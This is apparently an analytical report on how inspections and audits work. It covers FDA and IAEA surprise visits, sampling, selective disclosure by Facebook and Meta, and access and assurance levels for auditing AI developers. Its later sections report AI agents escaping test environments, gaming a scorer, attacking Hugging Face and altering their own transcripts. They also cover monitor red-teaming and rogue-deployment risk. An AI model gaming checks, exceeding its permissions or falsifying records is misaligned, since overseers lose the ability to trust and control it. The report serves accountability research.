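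By May 2024, FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections but only 32 announced ones. Travel restrictions, a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work in China, and FDA expected the full evaluation to take several more years. In January 2025, FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

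In May 2025, before this question was answered, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants beyond the two pilot countries. The law firm Cooley noted in its briefing *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) that the change could affect every foreign plant that makes FDA-regulated products, but that FDA had released no details of how it would work.

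In support of the change, FDA said that inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though the foreign plants had weeks of notice. Inspectors can therefore still find plenty of problems at plants that have been warned, but the comparison cannot show what effect the warning had, because it covers different plants in different countries. FDA also argued that the change would be fairer to American manufacturers, who rarely get any warning. That argument does not depend on how many extra problems surprise inspections uncover.

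An unannounced visit can be hard to keep secret. Inspectors based in the United States may need several months to get visas and arrange travel. After the first Indian programme, FDA stopped involving plants in the investigators' visa applications and hotel bookings, because a plant that books the hotel knows the date. Investigators have also generally relied on the plant to supply an interpreter, so even on an unannounced visit they may hear the workers' answers through someone the company chose.

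### Nuclear sites: notice in hours

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives much shorter notice. Its 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements with individual countries, normally requires 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons for the visit. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for another check can see a different building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency's older standard agreement also lets it carry out some routine inspections with no notice, on the principle of random sampling.

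Inspectors with this short-notice access may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, and to uranium mines and closed facilities. They can ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. The government may send escorts if they do not delay the inspectors, and it may arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets and sensitive nuclear designs. It learns the inspectors' names well in advance and can object to them. It must also give them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that a visa application does not reveal an upcoming visit.

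Short notice suits nuclear inspection partly because some of the evidence is hard to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed environmental sampling for months at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. When the inspectors took samples, they noticed that the premises had changed considerably since their first visit. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match the material Iran had declared. But an inspector who wants to see which machines are running in a building has to arrive before anyone can switch them off or remove them.

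### The case for giving notice

The most practical argument for giving notice is that it helps ensure the right people and papers are available to the inspector. The FDA announces some domestic inspections for this reason. Notice matters most when the inspector has to understand a complicated organisation, and Klerks and colleagues' finding about announced visits is consistent with this. However, the Danish surveyors reported no trouble finding staff or data at the hospitals they visited unannounced. Unlike hospitals, small factories and research teams may not always be operating when an inspector arrives.

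Without advance notice, an inspector may also arrive when a plant is not operating. Fitzgerald and Loh (2025) explain in *FDA expands unannounced inspections* that, at least in theory, notice helps ensure that a plant is manufacturing during the visit. In the first phase of the Indian pilot, FDA investigators reached one plant that had gone out of business and another whose staff said they were not ready for an inspection. In both cases, FDA sent the investigators to a different plant the next day. At two other sites, a foreign regulator was already there when FDA arrived, but this caused no difficulty.

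Safety and security make unannounced inspections harder to run. FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced pilot inspection for their own safety, although most earlier inspections needed only one. The doubling of staff in the invented example reflects this. FDA was already short of investigators, with seven of the nine posts in its China office vacant in June 2024. A site with valuable secrets also has good reason to refuse entry to someone it doesn't know. The IAEA addresses this by having its inspectors approved in advance, so the site knows who might come but not when.

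The remaining argument is that surprise visits damage cooperation. People who feel ambushed may be less willing to explain their work to an auditor, and a company that invited the auditor can withdraw the invitation. Kosola and colleagues cite earlier research in which announced restaurant inspections encouraged managers to take more active control of food safety. But the studies of care found little sign of resentment. Danish hospital staff reacted well to unannounced surveys, and Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced inspections reduced the burden on nursing homes. None of this shows how a company would react if a surprise visit could cost it a lot of money.

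An inspector can give notice without letting the auditee choose the date. FDA says that domestic companies cannot negotiate the day or time even when it announces an inspection. It has often offered foreign plants several dates, according to Fitzgerald and Loh. A plant with a choice of dates can pick a quiet week, which helps it even if the notice is too short to hide anything.

### Semi-announced visits

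Semi-announced visits, where the inspector announces a window of dates but not the exact day, are a compromise. *Publication of inspection frameworks* describes how the Dutch health inspectorate announces a round of inspections on a theme, such as hygiene in operating theatres, and then makes unannounced visits over the following months. Hospitals can keep the relevant people and documents available, but they cannot prepare for a particular day.

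Announcing a window instead of a date also makes hiding things more expensive. Suppose the factory in the invented example pays £500 a day to keep its solvent elsewhere. Hiding it for a one-day visit on a known date costs £500. If the regulator says only that it will come within the next eight weeks, the factory may have to keep the solvent away for 56 days, at a cost of £28,000. Some factories would find it cheaper to build a proper store.

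The window does little against a breach that staff can hide while the inspector waits at reception. Kosola and colleagues cite a study of food-service businesses in which one day's notice affected the grades. One hour was too short to correct violations, but it let managers get organised for the visit. In a kitchen, an hour's warning might therefore provide much of the practical benefit of notice with little effect on the inspection's results, but an hour is long enough to delete a computer file.

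An auditee can also relax once the visit is over. FDA has begun to use one-day inspections for plants it considers low-risk, and FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026) reports that investigators do not have to tell the plant that they plan to stay only a day. They can extend the visit if they find a safety problem. A regulator that uses windows could keep auditees similarly uncertain by returning to a few randomly chosen sites before the window closes.

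## What can an auditor conclude from evidence the developer selects?

An auditor rarely has time to read every record, even on an unannounced visit. She reads a sample, and her conclusions about the rest are sound only if that sample is representative.

### What 300 clean records prove

Suppose a developer forbids staff to use a new model before its safety review is complete, and records every request for access. Of the 100,000 records, 1,000 (1 per cent) show somebody getting access too early. If an auditor draws one record at random, she has a 99 per cent chance of getting a clean one. The chance that 300 random records are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. In general, if a fraction f of the records show a breach and the auditor draws n at random, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

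| Records that show a breach | Chance of finding one in 100 records | In 300 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

The bottom row shows why sampling is better for testing a claim that staff nearly always follow a policy than a claim that nobody ever broke it. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every breach she reads. If she would overlook half of them, her chance of finding a breach in 300 records falls from 95 to 78 per cent in the top row.

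None of these figures holds if the company picks the sample. It could hand over 300 of its 99,000 clean records, or 30,000, and the auditor would have no chance of finding a breach. Even if she draws at random, she will find nothing if somebody has first removed the 1,000 bad records, which would shrink the set by only 1 per cent. If somebody removes 900 of them, her chance of finding a breach in a random sample of 300 falls to 26 per cent. Records may be missing without any dishonesty, since one research team might log its requests in a different system.

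If the auditor reads 300 records and finds no breaches, she can say that breaches probably occur in less than 1 per cent of the set she drew them from. To say the same about the company, she needs evidence from outside that set that it is complete, such as a count of the staff accounts that queried the model.

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what she assumes when evidence is missing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that a system complies with a rule, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Under a presumption of compliance, a company gains by withholding damaging records. If auditors instead presumed a breach until the company showed otherwise, gaps in the records would count against it. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want auditors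 to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do. But an auditor can do this only for evidence she knows to ask for.

An omission does less harm if readers know about it. New York City requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose staff. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules allow an audit to leave out certain historical data, such as data from a particular period, but require public disclosure of the omission. Readers can then discount the result or ask what happened during that period.

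### Facebook's missing users

Facebook gave academics studying misinformation data on how people interacted with web links, through a research consortium called Social Science One. In September 2021, after the academics had worked with the data for about two years, Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the data covered only people who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, had noticed the flaw when he compared the data with other figures Facebook had released. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021), the company apologised by email and in a conference call with 47 people.

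Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their research note *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, measured how the correction changed their own results. The note had examined a different gap that researchers already knew about. The data covered only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely than other links to pass that threshold, so the data exaggerated its share of clicks. In a representative sample from Nielsen, an audience measurement company, fake news made up 2.5 per cent of clicks from Facebook in December 2018, compared with 10 per cent in Facebook's original data and 7 per cent in the corrected data. When the researchers limited the Nielsen sample to the links in Facebook's data, they also got 7 per cent.

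The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of the gap they knew about, but not the effect of the missing users. The mismatch between 10 and 7 per cent already appeared in their original results, but it could have had other causes, such as a different balance of mobile and desktop use. The error also made Facebook look worse than it was, so the company had no obvious reason to introduce it on purpose.

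### Independence by permission

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later cooperated much more closely with a group of academics, seventeen of whom worked with its researchers on studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer and spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

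The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and could watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was already using some. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

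Meta also influenced which results came out first. It recommended starting with the experiments that changed what people saw on the platforms, and its researchers told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the recommendation may have been innocent, but the first headlines were mostly good for Meta.

Meta presented the partnership as unusually open. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics took no money from Meta and that Meta could not restrict their findings. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and an archive at the University of Michigan was to hold the data, without users' identities, for others to check. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on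 Role of Social Media Algorithms* adds that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and that the academics had the final say over the writing. These are good protections against a company that wants to suppress or rewrite a result, but they are weaker against one that doesn't disclose a data set, because researchers can't register a plan to analyse data they don't know about.

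The protections also left Meta free to change its platform during the research. From late September to late December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with one that shows the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the study did not report them. In a separate data set from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent over a period overlapping the experiment. Much of the usual feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures, although the periods do not match exactly and the two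 teams defined untrustworthy news differently.

Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and had warned that the questions were more complex than Meta suggested. The full list of changes is still not public, but a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes 12 of them.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

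The finding about Facebook's feed could be right for the autumn of 2020 but wrong for an ordinary month. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which auditors are right about what they examined but somebody treats their finding as true of the whole company. They describe four ways it can happen with AI developers.

Portfolio blindness is a term for examining only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

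Configuration drift means the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. Even if the model stays the same, it may behave differently after the developer connects it to a new tool, loosens a filter or changes its standing instructions. The emergency changes to Facebook's feed are a close parallel.

Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when other software links it to several tools and lets it work for hours. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

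Finally, the auditor may check the security of the public service and miss a weaker point behind it. If a company protects its public interface well but leaves its weights exposed on an internal server, a thief can copy the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

Picking systems at random would reduce portfolio blindness, but the auditor would need a complete list of the developer's systems. The other errors can occur even when the auditor examines the right system.

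### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with deeper access can learn more about whatever the company supplies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, when outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on querying the models and examining their answers.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
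|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask test questions and search for inputs that make the model fail | The cause of a failure, and failures that no test has triggered |
| Gray-box | Use some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs, to guide that search | Whatever internals the company keeps back |
| White-box | Study the model's internal workings, interfere with them directly and train the model further | How the company built the model and uses it |
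| Outside-the-box | Examine source code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | The model's behaviour, unless the auditor can also query it |

Black-box testing is a kind of sampling, because the auditor sees only the answers to the questions she thought of, out of a practically unlimited number. An attacker will look for questions she missed. White-box access makes the search for those much more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. Researchers have used this method to find strings of unintelligible text that make models misbehave and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

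The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues report that researchers have undone this training almost entirely with a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning therefore gives the auditor a chance of finding abilities that the model doesn't normally show, but that a thief or a customer might bring out.

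Access to internals can also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only in the conversations she tries. If she could show that the model's internal state does not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, she would have stronger evidence that it does not pander in this way. Methods for reading internal states are still imperfect, however, so failing to find the distinction would not prove that none exists.

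*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels that take account of both the tester's access to the model and how much information the tester gets. It treats the time available separately.

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
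- AL2 combines gray-box access with substantial information, and might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a much larger jump, or a case where the decision to release depends on the tests.

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not say what those standards require in practice. A shared vocabulary would help, because writers don't agree on where black-box access ends. Charnock and colleagues class access to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible output, as gray-box. Brundage and colleagues include closely related scores in a package they call black-box. Readers of an audit report should therefore check the list of what the auditor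 received as well as the access label.

Even AL3 would not solve the problem of the missing records, because an auditor can examine every part of the model she is given without learning that the company has another.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit's conclusion and are easily confused with the similarly abbreviated scale for the tester's access. Brundage and colleagues gave the following estimates in January 2026 and called the costs very uncertain.

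| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a small number of months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

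At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through an API. She can try several versions of the model and switch some safeguards off. She also sees a limited amount of internal material about the system and interviews a few key staff. She can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take great skill to bring out, undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. She may also be unable to tell whether staff do what the documents describe, and she has to assume that most of what the company tells her is true. Her conclusion goes out of date quickly and covers little beyond the system she tested.

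An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She has gray-box access to the key systems, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. She repeats some of the company's own evaluations, reads records of its decisions and interviews staff in several departments. She also checks that the model she is testing is the one customers use. This should expose negligence, departures from policy in the areas she examines, and test results the company picked because they were favourable. It would still miss undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment and problems in areas she did not sample. Her conclusions, like those drawn from the 300 access records, depend on the assumption that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her.

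AAL-3 would give auditors much more control over the choice of evidence. They would have white-box access to every model, authority to examine any system or decision, and a continuous view of internal communications about safety. They could interview anyone relevant. With good enough compute accounting, they should be able to detect major undisclosed training runs and most other concealment. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception that used compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties, and they might not notice that hardware had been tampered with before it reached the company. Their conclusions would depend on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

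AAL-4 assumes that a well-resourced company will use every opportunity to cheat. Several independently selected teams would monitor it continuously, using tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, and would take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this could detect selective disclosure and fairly small hidden training runs, but not a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. They took the idea partly from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

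Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At either level, a company that hid a model well could get the same result as one with nothing to hide. The lists of what each level can detect are judgements, not measured success rates. One way to measure detection at the lower levels would be to plant known problems in a company's records and count how many the auditors find.

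### Was AAL-2 ready by mid-2026?

Brundage and colleagues said that AAL-2 would need investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. Parts of AAL-2 were in use by the middle of the year. METR had access that went beyond AAL-1 in some respects for its risk report on four companies, but its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to AAL-1. Neither project appears to have combined all the main elements of AAL-2, including months of work, repeated company evaluations, staff interviews and a check on the models in use.

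The forecast therefore does not seem to have come true. Such an audit may still have been feasible, as forecast, since a company that could have hosted one may not have wanted to. The agreements OpenAI later signed with four outside organisations promise broader access, which might bring an AAL-2 audit closer if the assessors can use it fully.

### The risk to secrets

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to give outsiders deep access. Charnock and colleagues warn that even log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. An evaluator who can study a model's safety filters may learn how to get past them, and a malicious one could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

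Casper and colleagues reply that companies can give auditors most of the benefits of white-box access without letting them copy the model. An auditor could send her analysis to the company's servers through a special API and receive only the results. Or she could develop her tests on a mock version of the model and data, then have the company run them on the real ones. If she needed more flexibility, she could work in a secure room on the company's premises. Confidentiality agreements would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers regularly hire one another's researchers, so a company's own employees may be more likely than its auditors to pass on know-how to a competitor.

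These are reasonable answers, but some of the technology is unproven. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor might be able to reconstruct the model's weights from the results of certain calculations, and that researchers have not yet designed an API that is both flexible and secure enough. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that can run a test without exposing the model to the auditor or the test to the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in production.

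These safeguards also take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms to shorten negotiations. They argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burdens, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. That argument is weak, because a company that volunteers for a short API test has not shown it would gain from opening its files.

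### Whether more access gives better conclusions

Cen and Alur argue that no form of access is best for every purpose, but that black-box access to the finished model should be the minimum. An auditor who sees only the training data, the training method, or the model's design without its weights cannot tell how the model will behave, because the same data, method or design can produce very different models. Answers from the finished model are direct evidence of its behavior. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat, reveal few trade secrets, and can stay the same when a developer changes the model's internal design.

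This does not show that an auditor can have too much access to the model itself. Cen and Alur agree that someone with the weights can do everything a black-box tester can do, and more. They also accept that black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In their example, Facebook once gave emotional reactions such as the angry face five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. Its data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training method might have led Facebook to reconsider the weighting.

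Cen and Alur's disagreement with Casper and colleagues is partly about what an audit is for. Many of Cen and Alur's examples are rules that an auditor can test with a moderate number of queries, such as a requirement that hiring software select men and women at similar rates. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities, which ordinary queries may never reveal.

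Cen and Alur overstate one point when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That could be true only if the company supplied the same system it deploys and did not adjust it for the test.

Simpler tests can still be the practical choice for an auditor with a fixed budget. If a company runs 20 systems, she may learn more about it from short black-box tests of them all than from three months spent on one model's weights, especially if nobody has examined most of the systems before. She would still depend on someone to tell her how many systems there are.

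## What have assessors inside AI companies seen, and what could they not check?

METR has done several assessments using AI companies' internal material, on terms that varied widely. In October 2025, it summarised its review of the safety tests behind gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered four companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

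| | gpt-oss review | *Frontier Risk Report* | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, alongside other outside reviewers | METR | Two METR staff, one Redwood researcher |
| Time | Length of review not stated | Four-week assessment window | Six days on site |
| Supplied by the company | Draft paper, description of training data, transcripts from another model | Most capable internal models, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, interviews with staff, free use of a model |
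| Produced by the assessors | 17 recommendations | Tests of the models | Searches, classifications and a reconstructed timeline |
| Power to redact | OpenAI had to approve the post | Each company, for its own non-public information | OpenAI, for almost all non-public information |
| Declared limits | No view on the model's overall abilities or on whether to release it | Not designed for "robust accountability" | No view on training, safeguards, later break-ins or OpenAI's response |

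### Checking OpenAI's methods

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on dangerous tasks before releasing it. The aim was to see whether the model would reach "High", a level of dangerous capability in the company's safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR's job was to examine the method.

OpenAI decided in advance that each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and suggest either a better way of drawing out dangerous abilities or an additional test. OpenAI's staff also had to be able to carry out the recommendation within 14 business days. The first results METR saw came from another model, o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the method.

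Within these limits, the review improved the tests. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the High threshold, had outscored experts on three of four biology tests, which made the fourth, ProtocolQA, especially important. METR urged OpenAI to check that test more thoroughly. An earlier version of it had overstated how well models performed, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed.

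The partly addressed recommendation was to have clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. This was therefore a review of methods rather than an audit, because METR could comment on how OpenAI measured the model but could not tell whether the measurements should have led to a High rating.

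METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. After reading METR's draft post, OpenAI asked for one material change. It wanted METR to remove a reference, in the discussion of risk thresholds, to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote, but readers still can't tell what changed between the two versions of the paper.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

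Anthropic writes reports on the risks from its models, and METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately works against the people using it. The second, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

The other three reviews each covered one section of a longer risk report. Two were about the risks of automating research and development, and one was about misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings.

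The reviews also appeared weeks or months after the reports. METR published its review of a section in the February 2026 report on 8 May, and its last review of the August report on 5 November. In the meantime, the public had only Anthropic's account, whatever METR may have told the company privately.

In this kind of review, the company makes the argument and the reviewer looks for weaknesses, so selective disclosure is hard to spot. METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring systems depended less on the company's account, because a successful attack shows that a monitor has a weakness, however well the company has described it. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and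 one Redwood employee also found new vulnerabilities.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change within months.

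According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks.

METR could measure the agents' means itself by setting tasks for the models the companies shared. To assess opportunity, which depends on a company's monitoring and security, METR relied more on what the companies told it. The red-teaming at Anthropic provided some direct evidence, but only about part of one company's defences.

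Any of the four companies could have withdrawn before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR had agreed not to disclose a withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company started the process and left. If companies with embarrassing results are more likely to leave, a report based on those that stay will make the industry look safer than it is. METR offered this option because it wanted companies to take part in a first attempt. All four named companies stayed, but joining carried little risk for a company that could leave without anyone knowing.

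METR says its need for good relationships with companies also affected smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editorial caution, but avoiding comparisons makes the report less useful to anyone who wants to know which company has the weakest controls.

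### The investigation at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks searched for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them came to share an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them apparently looking for information about the scorer.

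OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them. The investigators did not examine the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

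OpenAI also set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, but the difference is small in practice because almost all the records the team reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model gained administrator access that day to the software that agents used to install programs. The investigators had no mandate to check whether this was the first time a model had gained such access. They had better support for the end date, since Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with that.

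The dates still left out a good deal. OpenAI had said in a public presentation that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to break into the company's own systems after 13 July. The team saw no transcripts from those later break-ins.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The team questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not query the company's systems directly and had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices.

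The assessors also could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test how the model would behave if, for example, its task were possible.

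### How two days became six

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. The investigators reported gaps in the data after each of the first two visits, and OpenAI invited them back both times.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team learned about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI | The team did not know how complete the set was, and got the full copy of the message board only late on the last day |
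| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The set contained only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | The set contained nearly all the agents that had used the board |

Each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. The copy of the board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files. After the team pieced these together, there were about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

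The investigators could use the board to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. Some agent must have written each message, so they could pick messages at random and search the transcripts for the agent that wrote them. On the second visit they picked 100 messages, 15 of them about the attack, and traced only three of the 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

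OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a sensible way to find striking examples, but it could easily miss some of the agents involved.

The investigators had already given OpenAI a list of the broader data they wanted on 3 August, but offered to continue without it if they could state the limitation in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying the data would take a long time to assemble. After the 30 per cent estimate, OpenAI collected a fuller set, this time including every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address.

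The team drew another 100 messages at random to test the new set. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and it believed that agents in the set had also written six of the other seven. One miss in a random sample of 100 gives 95 per cent confidence that agents outside the set wrote no more than about 5 per cent of the messages. Wijk and colleagues put the coverage at "well over 95%", which is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support.

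The message board thus served as an outside check on whether the transcripts were complete, but it was not fully independent, because OpenAI had supplied the copy. Agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 per cent of the messages agents had sent through the same software, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully.

The extra four days changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The Indian Express that the team learned only on its last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. Until the third visit, the investigators had also mistaken the name of one of the most important agents for a project phase. On that visit, they discovered that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

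### Records that the agents had altered

Agents had altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7 per cent, so those parts do not show what the agents really did. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. An earlier automated search for deception had missed them, and the later search that found the 96 is known to have missed others, so the true number is probably higher.

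The agents' written reasoning suggests that many did this because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. In every case the investigators saw, agents said they altered the transcript to fool the scorer, not people.

The investigators looked for larger or subtler alterations and found none. They argue that the gap between crude tests and untraceable tampering is wide, so they would have expected to find some cases in between. That is a good reason to trust most of the transcripts, although they accept that very successful tampering might be invisible to anyone who has only the transcript.

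Other records were incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the software environments the agents ran in sometimes reset themselves. The team estimated that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

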